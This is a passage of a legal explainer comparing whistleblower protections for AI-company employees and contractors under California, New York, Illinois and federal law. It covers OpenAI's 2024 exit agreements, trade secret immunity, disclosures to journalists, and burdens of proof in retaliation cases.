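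A good argument for the rule is that the company can often fix a fault sooner than a regulator could. But telling a supervisor usually reveals who raised the concern, and New York does not require AI companies to provide an anonymous channel. Section 740 does not explicitly require employees to give their names, so an anonymous note might satisfy the rule, but the employee would later have to prove that they sent it and that a supervisor received it.

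The duty applies to employees who approach a public body themselves, but not to those who give information to one that is already investigating. The RAISE Act does not exempt people who use the new incident-reporting mechanism from this duty. The Act does shield incident reports from public records requests, and its wording seems to include reports from members of the public. But this protection covers only reports of critical safety incidents, so an employee's warning about a danger that has not yet materialised may not qualify.

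### Does section 740 replace what lawmakers removed?

Bores's explanation is largely right about what employees can report. Section 740 covers dangers even when no law is broken, as the original bill did, and it does not require a threat to 100 people. Employees can also report to many more recipients than just the developer and the attorney general.

Even so, dropping the section left some people with less protection. The original bill would not have required whistleblowers to tell their employer first. It would have barred companies from preventing disclosures as well as punishing them, whereas section 740 covers only retaliation. It would also have protected unpaid advisers, while section 740 covers people who aren't contractors only if they receive "wages or other remuneration". Finally, it would have covered an employee who foresaw $1 billion in losses but no threat to health or safety,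 even if the company had broken no law.

The original bill would also have barred a testing firm from punishing an employee who warned about a client's model. It prohibited retaliation by a large developer's contractors and subcontractors as well as by the developer, and it covered warnings that the developer's activities were dangerous. Since AI companies use outside specialists to look for dangerous behaviour, this is probably the most important protection that New York gave up.

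A pending bill, not specific to AI, would expand New York's general whistleblower law. BillTrack50's *NY A07743* (2025) describes the bill as protecting employees who report "improper business activities", including breaches of an employer's internal rules. Those rules might include an AI company's unpublished safety procedures, in which case an employee who reported that the company had ignored them would not need to identify a law it had broken. The bill's last recorded action was its referral to the Assembly's labour committee on 7 January 2026. If it does not pass by the end of 2026, when the legislative session ends, its sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

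### What Illinois's AI law adds

Illinois did include whistleblower rules in its AI law, and most of them closely match California's. Section 20 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* protects covered employees of frontier developers who report a violation of the Act or a danger from a catastrophic risk. The casualty and damage thresholds and the reasonable cause standard are the same as California's. Developers may not use a contract or policy to prevent these disclosures and must tell covered employees about their rights.

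The Illinois rules are narrower than California's, partly because they cover only dangers from frontier models. California also covers dangers from smaller general-purpose models made by a frontier developer. An Illinois employee who discovers that one of the company's small models is dangerous would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Illinois also defines a critical safety incident slightly more narrowly than California, which affects who counts as a covered employee. In Illinois, theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, while California's whistleblower rules also count theft that results in property damage or loss. A security engineer who protects the weights could still qualify in Illinois, but would have to connect the job to the risk of physical harm.

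Illinois's list of who can receive a report includes all of California's recipients plus the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, a single agency that also receives the companies' incident reports. California's list does not include its equivalent office.

The Illinois Act does not require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework until 1 January 2028, a year after it takes effect. Until then, departing from a framework will not in itself violate the Act, but the ban on materially false or misleading statements about compliance applies from the start. An employee who reports a broken safety promise in 2027 should therefore look for a public statement that the company was keeping it.

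### The anonymous channel and the hotline

Illinois requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. California requires the same kind of channel, with the same standard of belief, monthly and quarterly updates, and exception for accused executives, though some law-firm notes present the Illinois requirement as going further. Both states require only that the process be "reasonable" and let the company decide who runs it.

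Illinois will, however, make it easier to find out which companies must have one. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state agency, which must publish a list of those that have filed. New York's RAISE Act requires a similar list. A company missing from the list may be exempt, or it may have failed to file.

Covered employees in Illinois can also report through the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. The Act does not require the hotline to employ anyone who understands AI or to keep callers' identities secret.

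### Can the public obtain an employee's report?

Illinois lawmakers evidently meant to exempt employees' reports from public records requests, but they seem to have made a drafting mistake. The Act exempts "any covered employee report made under Section 30" from the state's Freedom of Information Act. But employees make their reports under section 20, and section 30 provides only that the Act's duties add to those in other laws.

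A court could treat the reference as an obvious error and apply the exemption to section 20. If it read the words literally, the exemption would protect nothing, and the state would need another ground for refusing to release a report. The amendment to the Freedom of Information Act does not help, because it refers back to the faulty provision. Until a court or the legislature settles this, an employee would be wise to leave out of a report any details that could identify them.

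The exemption would not stop officials from sharing a report within government. The Act also does not require Illinois to publish how many warnings employees send. California's attorney general must produce an annual anonymised report on disclosures from covered employees. The annual report in Illinois, due from 2029, must instead cover incidents that the state has reviewed. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to tell whether Illinois employees are using their new rights.

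### Illinois's general law already covers lawful dangers

The general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois both protect reports of lawful dangers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* rewrote the Illinois Whistleblower Act for claims arising or complaints filed from 1 January 2025. The Act now protects employees who believe in good faith that an activity either violates a state or federal law, rule or regulation, or "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". As in New York, either ground is enough. Some commentary treats New York as the only one of the three states with this protection, which was correct until the end of 2024.

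Before the change, an employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the information disclosed a violation. The change widened what employees could report and lowered the standard of belief. Illinois's general law now sets a lower standard than New York's law, which requires reasonable belief, and a lower one than Illinois's own AI Act.

In Illinois, an employee can report to a government or law enforcement agency, a supervisor, a principal officer or a board member. The law also protects information given to a state or local public body that is investigating, or in a proceeding that such a body has started. The employee does not have to tell the employer first. The law does not mention Congress, however, and a member of Congress probably does not count as a "government agency". New York's list is therefore safer for someone who wants to approach federal lawmakers.

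New York also gives more protection to employees who refuse to take part in something dangerous. Illinois protects a refusal only if the employee believes in good faith that taking part would result in a violation of the law. An Illinois engineer could warn the authorities about a lawful but dangerous release, but this protection would not cover them if the company fired them for refusing to work on it.

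The general law makes much of section 20 of the AI Act unnecessary. Any danger serious enough for section 20 should also be a substantial and specific danger under the general law, which covers employees in every role and has no 50-person threshold. Section 20 states that it does not limit the general law. It mainly adds the anonymous channel, the notices to staff and the ban on contracts that prevent disclosure. The AI Act creates no private right to sue, so an employee who suffered retaliation would have to bring a claim under the general law.

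The two laws together also reduce a problem with California's anonymous channel. In California, employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need more than that to be protected from retaliation. In Illinois, good faith is enough for both, because the general law requires nothing more. The report must still reach someone that law recognises, such as a board member or a manager with authority to correct the violation. If the company puts a junior lawyer in charge of the channel, an employee would do better to repeat the concern to a supervisor.

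### A protection with no named recipient

The AI Act also adds a sentence to the Illinois Whistleblower Act. From 1 January 2027, it bars companies from punishing staff who reveal, or threaten to reveal, "in good faith any violation" of the AI Act. This protection applies to all employees covered by the Whistleblower Act, including accountants and salespeople.

Unlike the general law's main protections, the new sentence does not specify who must receive the disclosure. Read literally, it could protect an employee who told a journalist about a violation, which would go well beyond California's SB 53 or New York's section 740. But a court might reason that lawmakers would have been more explicit if they had wanted to protect leaks to the press, and might limit the protection to disclosures made to the recipients listed elsewhere in the law. An employee who went to a newspaper in January 2027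 would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

The main protections cover an employee with "a good faith belief" that a violation has occurred, but the new sentence covers someone who discloses "any violation" in good faith, so an employer could argue that there must have been an actual violation. An employee who might be mistaken would be safer reporting to an agency or a supervisor, where the law clearly protects an honest mistake. The new sentence also covers only violations of the AI Act, so it would not protect someone who told a journalist about a danger that broke no law.

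### Which contractors does Illinois protect?

The Illinois Whistleblower Act once covered people who worked "on a full-time, part-time, or contractual basis". Under the current definition, the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 174/5*, anyone whom an employer permits to work is an employee unless all three of these conditions apply:

- The person is free from the employer's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
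- The work is outside the employer's usual course of business, or the person does it outside all of the employer's places of business.
- The person is in an independently established trade, occupation, profession or business.

The Illinois change excludes independent contractors, as Mondaq's *Illinois Broadens Scope of Whistleblower Act* says, but only if they are truly independent. Calling someone a contractor is not enough. A red-teamer who works at the company's offices, on tests that are a normal part of developing its models, does not meet the second condition, so they are an employee. One who works from home may well meet it, and their protection would then depend on how closely the company directs the work and whether they have an established business.

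Illinois law is less clear about former employees. It bars companies from intentionally interfering with a former employee's new job, but unlike New York's law, it does not expressly include former employees in its definition of an employee. Someone who reports a danger before leaving the company has a stronger case than someone who first reports it afterward.

### A contractor who fears a lawful release

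Suppose a frontier developer hires a freelance biologist for six weeks to test a new model. The biologist finds that the model gives accurate help with making a poison, and reasonably believes that someone could use it to kill up to 30 people. Managers read the results and decide to release the model anyway.

The release may well be lawful. None of the three AI laws forbids a company to release a model simply because it is dangerous. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Suppose also that the company has described its tests honestly, followed its safety framework and broken no other law. The biologist writes to the state attorney general, and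 the company ends the contract early because of the letter.

In New York, section 740 would probably protect the biologist. It covers individual contractors, and it covers dangers even when no law is broken. Thirty possible deaths from a particular poison should count as a substantial and specific danger. The biologist did not have to notify a supervisor first, because the managers already knew about the problem and had decided not to fix it.

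In California, the biologist would need a court to treat them as an employee, and their letter would still not qualify for protection. Section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation of law, and SB 53 requires a risk to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in property damage. A permanent member of the company's safety team could also lose their job for sending the same letter.

In Illinois, the AI Act would not help either, because the danger is too small. The general law would protect the biologist if they counted as an employee under the three conditions. A biologist working in the company's laboratory under its direction would have a good claim, but one who ran an independent consultancy from home would probably have none.

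New York therefore protects this contractor best, although it is the only one of the three states without AI-specific whistleblower rules. California would better protect a safety employee who feared that a model could kill hundreds of people and did not trust their manager. That employee could go straight to the attorney general, while in New York they would have to tell a supervisor first unless an exception applied. MultiState notes that most of the major AI developers are in California, so many people who work on frontier models are unlikely to benefit from New York's broader law.

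### The three states compared

| Law | Who may speak | About what | To whom | On what belief | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California: section 1102.5** | Employees in any industry, but not contractors | Violations of law | A public agency, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Reasonable cause | Before SB 53 |
| **California: SB 53** | Covered employees of frontier developers | Dangers from a catastrophic risk, and violations of SB 53 | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem | Reasonable cause; good faith to use the anonymous channel | 1 January 2026 |
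| **New York: section 740** | Employees, former employees and individual contractors who are not employers themselves | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, even if lawful | A supervisor, or a public body, usually after telling the employer | Reasonable belief | 26 January 2022, in its present form |
| **Illinois: Whistleblower Act** | Employees, including contractors who are not truly independent | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to employees, public health or safety, even if lawful | A government or law enforcement agency, a supervisor, a principal officer or a board member; no recipient named for violations of the AI Act | Good faith | 1 January 2025, in its present form; the sentence on AI Act violations takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
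| **Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act** | Covered employees of frontier developers | Dangers from a catastrophic risk, and violations of the Act | The same recipients as under SB 53, plus the state emergency management agency | Reasonable cause; good faith to use the anonymous channel | Not yet in force; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

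## What can an employee lawfully say outside the company, and to whom?

The First Amendment limits what governments can do about speech, so it does not stop a private employer from firing someone for talking to a newspaper or from requiring staff to agree in advance to keep quiet. Whistleblower laws override some of those agreements, but mostly for reports to officials or to people inside the company.

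### Contracts, shares and trade secrets

AI companies commonly require new employees to sign a confidentiality agreement covering non-public information, such as test results, code and launch plans. The agreement usually still applies after the job ends. Because it restricts sharing facts, not opinions, a former researcher can say they no longer trust the company's leaders but cannot quote the internal memo that led them to that view.

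A non-disparagement clause also restricts opinions, and can forbid criticism based entirely on public information. Companies usually ask for one when someone leaves, in return for severance pay.

Equity can give a company power over people who have already left. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares or similar units, which "vest" in stages. Because a private company's shares have no public market, holders may have to wait for a tender offer, when current and former employees can sell. Someone shut out of those sales may be unable to turn valuable shares into cash, even though employees tend to regard vested equity as theirs, like salary already paid.

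Trade secret law applies alongside these contracts. Information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. A model's weights and training methods fit that definition well. A company might also claim that an email showing a manager skipped a safety test is a trade secret, but that argument would be weak. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the company can seek a court order and damages. For wilful and malicious conduct, the court can award an additional sum of up to twice those damages. Theft of trade secrets is also a federal crime, but prosecutors must prove that the accused intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically. That is harder to prove when the leaker was unpaid and trying to expose a danger.

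### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024 OpenAI combined several of these restrictions. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), an article on the news site Vox, made the terms public on 17 May that year. The exit agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or broke its terms, could lose all their vested equity. Piper noted that confidentiality agreements were common in Silicon Valley, but that threatening equity people had already earned was not.

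Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned that April without signing. His vested equity was worth nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth. Piper initially reported that he had to give it up. OpenAI later said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, whether or not they signed. By OpenAI's account he kept his, but he could not have known he would when he refused to sign.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the day after the article appeared. He confirmed that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" but said he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company's team had noticed it about a month earlier.

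On 22 May Vox published documents that were hard to reconcile with these apologies. A termination letter signed by Kwon required departing staff to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. The incorporation papers of the company that handled OpenAI's equity, which Altman had signed on 10 April 2023, contained a similar threat. They also let the company, at its "sole and absolute discretion", reduce to zero the equity of anyone it dismissed, and gave it control over who could take part in tender offers.

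Altman's signature shows only that he had the chance to learn of the terms. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a declaration filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

The documents also showed how OpenAI obtained signatures. In two cases that Vox reviewed, people had seven days to accept a long and complex agreement. One asked for an extra week and the other for two, and the company resisted, warning the second that not signing "could impact your equity". A third former employee consulted a lawyer and declined to sign. OpenAI then changed its threat, telling him he would be unable to sell his shares in future tender offers. The company could therefore still say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

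On 23 May, within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested units or enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms they had signed, according to CNBC (2024). It also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. The release did not cover mutual clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release applied to "a majority" of past employees.

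OpenAI said that former employees had historically been able to sell in tender offers at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. Vox wanted a firmer promise that the company would never exclude anyone for refusing to sign or for criticising it. The release also left confidentiality agreements in place, and the signatories of the Right to Warn letter, published 12 days later, still objected to them.

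### The complaint to the SEC

That summer, "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers urged the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates investment markets, to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from approaching regulators. They made the request in a letter of 1 July, after filing a formal complaint about the agreements, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

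The main rule, SEC Rule 21F-17, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. A company can break it merely by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC penalised Monolith Resources, a private energy company, for separation agreements that made departing staff give up their right to whistleblower awards.

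Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) followed up with a letter to Altman on 1 August, asking whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions, how many requests it had received from employees since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had allowed each disclosure. An agreement that made staff ask first would defeat the purpose of the rule, because they would have to identify themselves to the company before speaking to the government. However, the complaint remains an allegation and does not establish that OpenAI broke the rule.

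Even where it applies, the rule covers only possible securities violations. A company that deceived its investors about a model's safety might have committed one, so some AI safety concerns qualify. A warning that a model is dangerous does not qualify if the company has been honest with its investors. The rule also does not protect someone who goes to another agency or to a journalist.

### Which contracts do the state laws override?

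California's general whistleblower law has a large exception for trade secrets. Section 1102.5 forbids employers from making or enforcing any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents employees from reporting violations to the recipients it lists. But according to Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), the section does not apply to policies that protect "trade secret information", or to action against employees who violate the confidentiality of that information.

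Suppose an engineer outside the safety team gives a state agency training code to prove that the company has published a false statement. The company could say it fired the engineer for handing over the code, not for reporting the violation. A court might not let an employer use the exception so broadly, but the engineer would be safer describing the code and letting the agency ask for it.

SB 53's ban on contracts that silence covered employees is stronger. Section 1107.1, as reproduced by FindLaw, has no trade secret exception. It forbids both entering into such contracts and enforcing them, so it also limits contracts signed before SB 53 took effect. The Act separately forbids entering into contracts that block disclosures under section 1102.5, but not enforcing them, so its effect on older agreements of that kind is less clear.

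Illinois's general whistleblower law restricts company policies less than it restricts retaliation. Section 10 of the Whistleblower Act, the Illinois General Assembly's *Certain policies prohibited*, bars policies that prevent employees from reporting violations of law to a government agency. Its wording, unchanged since 2004, requires reasonable cause and does not mention dangers. An accountant at an AI company could therefore face a policy against reporting a danger that breaks no law, even though the company could not lawfully punish the accountant for reporting it to an agency in good faith.

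From January 2027, Section 20 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the AI Safety Measures Act, will forbid frontier developers from making contracts that prevent a covered employee from making any disclosure that the Whistleblower Act protects. Protected disclosures include a good-faith warning to an agency about a danger that breaks no law and is too small to count as a catastrophic risk, which California's contract bans do not cover.

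New York's section 740 (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*) does not prohibit these contracts, but it forbids employers to threaten or penalise current and former employees who use their rights under the section. Cancelling someone's equity because they warned Congress about a dangerous model would probably count as a penalty. The secrecy clause could still stay in the contract and deter people who do not know about this protection.

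Other state laws limit secrecy clauses whether or not the employee approaches the authorities. Under section 12964.5 of California's Government Code, a non-disparagement clause in an ordinary separation agreement may not stop someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including any conduct they have reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. The section does not restrict who may hear the disclosure. It requires employers to tell departing staff that they may consult a lawyer and to give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline may have only just met that requirement.

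The section is limited to unlawful acts, which excludes many AI risks, and it still lets employers protect trade secrets and confidential information unrelated to unlawful conduct. Comparable laws in Illinois and New York focus on employment wrongs such as discrimination and harassment, so they rarely help someone worried about a dangerous model.

California also bars employers from requiring employees to stay silent about working conditions, and from dismissing them for disclosing those conditions, under the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 232.5*. The law does not specify the audience, so a tester could tell a reporter that the safety team was working 90-hour weeks. The tester could not hand over the test results, because the section does not permit employees to reveal trade secrets or other proprietary information.

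### Trade secrets disclosed in confidence

The Defend Trade Secrets Act shields whistleblowers from liability under federal and state trade secret law for giving a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers a trade secret included in a court filing made under seal. Someone who sues over retaliation may give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, as long as they keep it sealed.

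The immunity also covers contractors and consultants, including the freelance red-teamers whom California's whistleblower laws exclude. Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in any contract governing confidential information. If they don't, they cannot recover the extra damages or their legal fees from an employee who did not receive the notice.

The immunity requires a suspected violation, so it does not cover a warning about a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, even though SB 53 protects such a warning. If the company sued over trade secrets in the warning, the employee could argue that the lawsuit was unlawful retaliation under SB 53. But a state law cannot grant immunity from a federal claim. The employee can reduce the legal risk by describing the danger without the technical details, or by identifying a possible violation connected with it, such as a failure to file an incident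 report.

The Act does not excuse obtaining the information unlawfully, such as by breaking into a colleague's account. It also grants immunity only under trade secret law. A company could still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, and the employee would have to rely on a state contract ban or persuade a court that enforcing the agreement would violate public policy.

### Is talking to a journalist ever protected?

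The whistleblower laws that protect AI employees in California and New York do not list journalists or the public as recipients.

New York State Senate's *Prohibition; health care employer who penalizes employees because of complaints*, the section after 740, protects health care workers' disclosures to "a news media outlet" or to a social media forum open to the public. A nurse who reasonably believes that a hospital is endangering patients by breaking the law can therefore go to a newspaper, usually after telling a supervisor and giving the hospital time to respond. An AI researcher asking a court to read the same right into section 740 would have to explain why the legislature included it in the health care section but not in 740.

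Federal case law supports the same conclusion. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two auditors whom Boeing had dismissed for speaking to a Seattle newspaper sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The federal appeals court that covers California held that the Act did not protect leaks to the media, even if a newspaper story might later bring the information to the authorities. The ruling does not bind state courts interpreting state law, but section 1102.5 lists similar recipients.

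The answer is uncertain only in Illinois, because the new sentence in its Whistleblower Act on AI Act violations doesn't specify who must receive a disclosure. Its wording copies the previous sentence, which covers violations of the Illinois Bivens Act, a December 2025 law on civil rights lawsuits against officials. This suggests that the drafters reused convenient wording, which weakens the argument that they deliberately chose to protect leaks about AI. If a court read the sentence to cover disclosures to the press, section 20 would also stop frontier developers from entering into contracts that prevented covered employees from making them.

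Employees can lawfully reach the public through legislatures, because California and New York both protect testimony at official hearings, which may be televised. Whistleblowers can also approach an individual legislator. Those behind the SEC complaint gave their letter to Grassley's office, which shared it with the Associated Press. Approaching a legislator is safest under New York's law, the only one of the three that names members of Congress.

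People can also speak publicly without disclosing anything confidential. When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of an OpenAI safety team in May 2024, he wrote that the company's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His statement was damaging, but it was an opinion and revealed no test result or internal document. A confidentiality agreement would not normally prevent such a statement, though a non-disparagement clause could.

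California law also forbids employers from controlling employees' political activities. This helps an employee who campaigns for an AI safety bill, as long as they do not use confidential information to do so.

### Outside evaluators and foreign regulators

Many AI employees would rather take a technical concern to an outside evaluator than to the police or a prosecutor, because an evaluator can understand the evidence and perhaps repeat the test. California and New York do not list evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures, so protection depends on the company's permission. An employee whose job includes sharing results with an evaluator does not break a promise of confidentiality by doing so, but may have no statutory protection if the company decides that they shared too much. This is the issue in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026.

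Illinois's Whistleblower Act offers slightly more. It protects a good-faith disclosure to a supervisor in an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor "makes the employer aware of the disclosure". An employee could therefore take a concern to a supervisor at an evaluation company working for the developer. But this provision would protect the employee only if the supervisor told the developer, which might expose the employee. It would not cover disclosures to an evaluator that had no contract with the developer.

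Evaluators' staff face similar restrictions. Ganz and Koch warn that a non-disclosure agreement can prevent an evaluator from reporting a serious risk to the developer's board, a regulator or the public, even when mass harm is imminent. Federal trade secret immunity would cover a confidential report to an official about a suspected violation, but not publication.

Ganz and Koch also suggest that Americans might turn to the European Union's AI Office, which has opened a whistleblowing channel, if no American agency has enough expertise. This could be a serious legal mistake, because SB 53 lists a "federal authority", New York's list consists of American institutions, and the trade secret immunity covers only federal, state and local officials. Section 1102.5 refers more generally to a "government or law enforcement agency", which leaves some room to argue that it includes a foreign agency.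 An employee in San Francisco would be safer reporting to an American agency and asking it to contact its European counterpart.

### Speaking together about working conditions

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. They can discuss pay, hours and working conditions with one another, with journalists and with the public. Employees generally must act as a group or speak for others, so the right does not cover a purely personal complaint. The Act excludes independent contractors and supervisors, and a senior researcher who hires or disciplines staff may count as a supervisor.

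The Act covers a safety concern only if it is also about working conditions. Testers who say publicly that managers are forcing them to rush evaluations through the night are discussing their working conditions, but if they say that the finished model could help terrorists, they are mainly discussing other people's safety. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, refused to protect nursing home workers who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because their concern was for the residents.

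Employees can also lose protection by publicly attacking their employer's product. In 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets criticising their station's programmes. The technicians were in a contract dispute, but the leaflets did not mention it. AI employees who criticise a model have a better chance of protection if they connect the criticism to a workplace dispute and leave out confidential information.

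The Board also ruled in 2023 that merely offering ordinary employees severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms could violate the Act. But its rulings often change with its membership, so an employee should get current advice before relying on this one.

### One test result, five listeners

Suppose a safety researcher finds that a model gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon that could kill hundreds of people. Their employer, a large frontier developer, then says in a published report that the model can't do this. The researcher's job is to assess these risks, so they are a covered employee in California and Illinois. They have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is real and that the statement is materially false.

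| Who hears about the result | California | New York | Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Federal trade secret immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manager** | Protected | Protected | Protected | Not needed, since the information stays inside the company |
| **State attorney general** | Protected | Protected, usually after telling a supervisor | Protected | Yes, if in confidence and solely to report a suspected violation |
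| **The researcher's own lawyer** | Not a listed recipient | Not a listed recipient | Not a listed recipient, except possibly for violations of the AI Act | Yes, on the same conditions |
| **Outside evaluator** | Not a listed recipient | Not a listed recipient | Possibly, if a supervisor at a contracted evaluator tells the company | No |
| **Reporter** | Not a listed recipient | Not a listed recipient | Unsettled for violations of the AI Act; otherwise no | No |

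Talking to a lawyer is safer than the table may suggest. Lawyers have a professional duty to keep their clients' confidences, so the company is unlikely to find out about the conversation. A lawyer can also report to the attorney general on the researcher's behalf, because the immunity covers indirect disclosures to officials. The researcher should still ask the lawyer before handing over documents, since copying large numbers of files may break other rules.

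Telling the evaluator would be lawful if the researcher had permission to share the result. Without permission, the researcher might breach the confidentiality agreement and face a trade secret claim, even if the evaluator kept the information private.

Going to the reporter carries the greatest legal risk. In California or New York, the company could probably dismiss the researcher for doing so and might sue over the confidential material. Publishing the model's instructions for the weapon could also cause the harm the researcher wants to prevent. If the researcher had already told the attorney general, that report would remain protected, but the leak would give the company a separate reason to dismiss them. A court would then have to decide whether the report or the leak had led to the dismissal.

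### What do the companies promise?

A company can offer more protection than the law requires. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, five months after the exit agreements became public. It also has a hotline that accepts anonymous reports.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Any non-disparagement clause would also have to let people disclose that it existed. In July 2024, one of the company's co-founders had acknowledged that some of its exit agreements contained non-disparagement terms.

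Meta and Google, which owns DeepMind, publish codes of conduct that prohibit retaliation and explain how to report misconduct. These codes apply to the whole workforce and are not designed for warnings about dangerous models. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 refers to whistleblower protections for employees who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

In the summer of 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative began campaigning for the leading AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies in full. Only OpenAI, of these five, had done so by then. SB 53 does not make companies publish the rules of the anonymous channel it requires. A job applicant may therefore be unable to check, before signing a confidentiality agreement, who reads the reports or whether contractors can use the channel.

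The legal force of a company's promise depends partly on where it appears. An employer can often change a promise in its staff handbook, but a large developer that breaks a promise in its published safety framework could violate SB 53.

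## What happens when an employee is punished for speaking?

A whistleblower law gives a dismissed employee a legal claim against the company, but it cannot physically prevent the dismissal. The employee usually has to bring the claim at their own risk while looking for another job. Suppose a safety researcher in California tells her manager on 1 March that the company has skipped a test promised in its published safety framework. On 20 April the company dismisses her, saying that she missed deadlines.

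### Proving retaliation

The employee must show that she made a protected disclosure, that the company knew about it, that the company harmed her, and that her disclosure contributed to the harm. The company can then try to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Her report qualifies under section 1102.5 because she told a superior about a suspected violation of SB 53. It qualifies even though reporting problems was part of her job, and even if her manager already knew about the skipped test. The California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that telling an employer about a violation it already knows of still counts as a disclosure. That case involved a nightclub worker who had complained to the owner about unpaid wages.

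She can easily prove that the company knew about her report, because she spoke to her manager in person. If she had used the company's anonymous channel, she would have to show that somebody had worked out who sent the report. Anonymity makes retaliation less likely but harder to prove. Section 1102.5 helps a little, because it also applies when an employer merely believes that an employee has made a report or may make one. A company that dismisses the wrong person, or dismisses someone to keep them from going to the attorney general, can therefore be liable. SB 53's rule on catastrophic risks does not include this wording.

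Dismissal is plainly a harm, but a researcher might instead lose a promotion, a project or the computing power needed for experiments. California courts ask whether the employer's action materially affected the terms of the job. In Illinois, the test is whether the action could dissuade a reasonable worker from reporting, which is probably easier to show. New York's definition of retaliation includes threats.

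A company could also punish a whistleblower's spouse. LawAI criticises SB 53 for not protecting family members, since couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. But Section 1102.5 forbids retaliation against an employee because a relative reported a violation of law, so the gap mainly affects relatives of people who report a danger that breaks no law.

The hardest part is usually proving that the company dismissed her for speaking, since few managers write that reason down. The researcher would look for other evidence, such as colleagues who missed similar deadlines and kept their jobs. She might also show that nobody had criticised her work before 1 March, or that the company skipped its normal warnings. The 50 days between her report and her dismissal also help her case, but the timing would count for much less if managers had already started to document her missed deadlines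 in January.

### Who has to prove what?

California makes retaliation cases unusually hard for employers to defend. The employee has to show only that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the decision. This is the ordinary standard of proof in civil cases. The employer must then meet a higher standard, "clear and convincing evidence", by showing it is highly probable that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons even without the report. Section 1102.6 of the Labor Code sets this rule for reports of violations, and SB 53 repeats it for covered employees who report catastrophic risks.

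The California Supreme Court confirmed how the rule works in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, complained that his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a shop. PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. The court held that Lawson did not have to prove this explanation was false. An employee can win even if the employer had a genuine complaint about their work, as long as the report contributed to the employer's decision and the employer can't prove it would have made the same decision without the report.

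New York's section 740 contains no such shift in the burden of proof. It gives the employer a defence if it acted on grounds other than the employee's report, and courts have generally borrowed their approach from discrimination cases. The employer offers a lawful reason, and the employee must then prove that the real reason was retaliation.

Illinois allows a defence only if the employer acted "solely" on other grounds. Read literally, that defence fails if the report played any part, which would make it stricter than California's. But the wording dates only from 2025 and does not specify how strong the employer's evidence must be. The employee must still prove the causal link between the report and the punishment.

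These differences could decide the researcher's case. A jury might find that her report contributed to the dismissal, but also that the company would somewhat more likely than not have dismissed her over the deadlines anyway. She would then win in California, where the company's proof must be clear and convincing, but probably lose in New York.

### Does the 90-day presumption apply?

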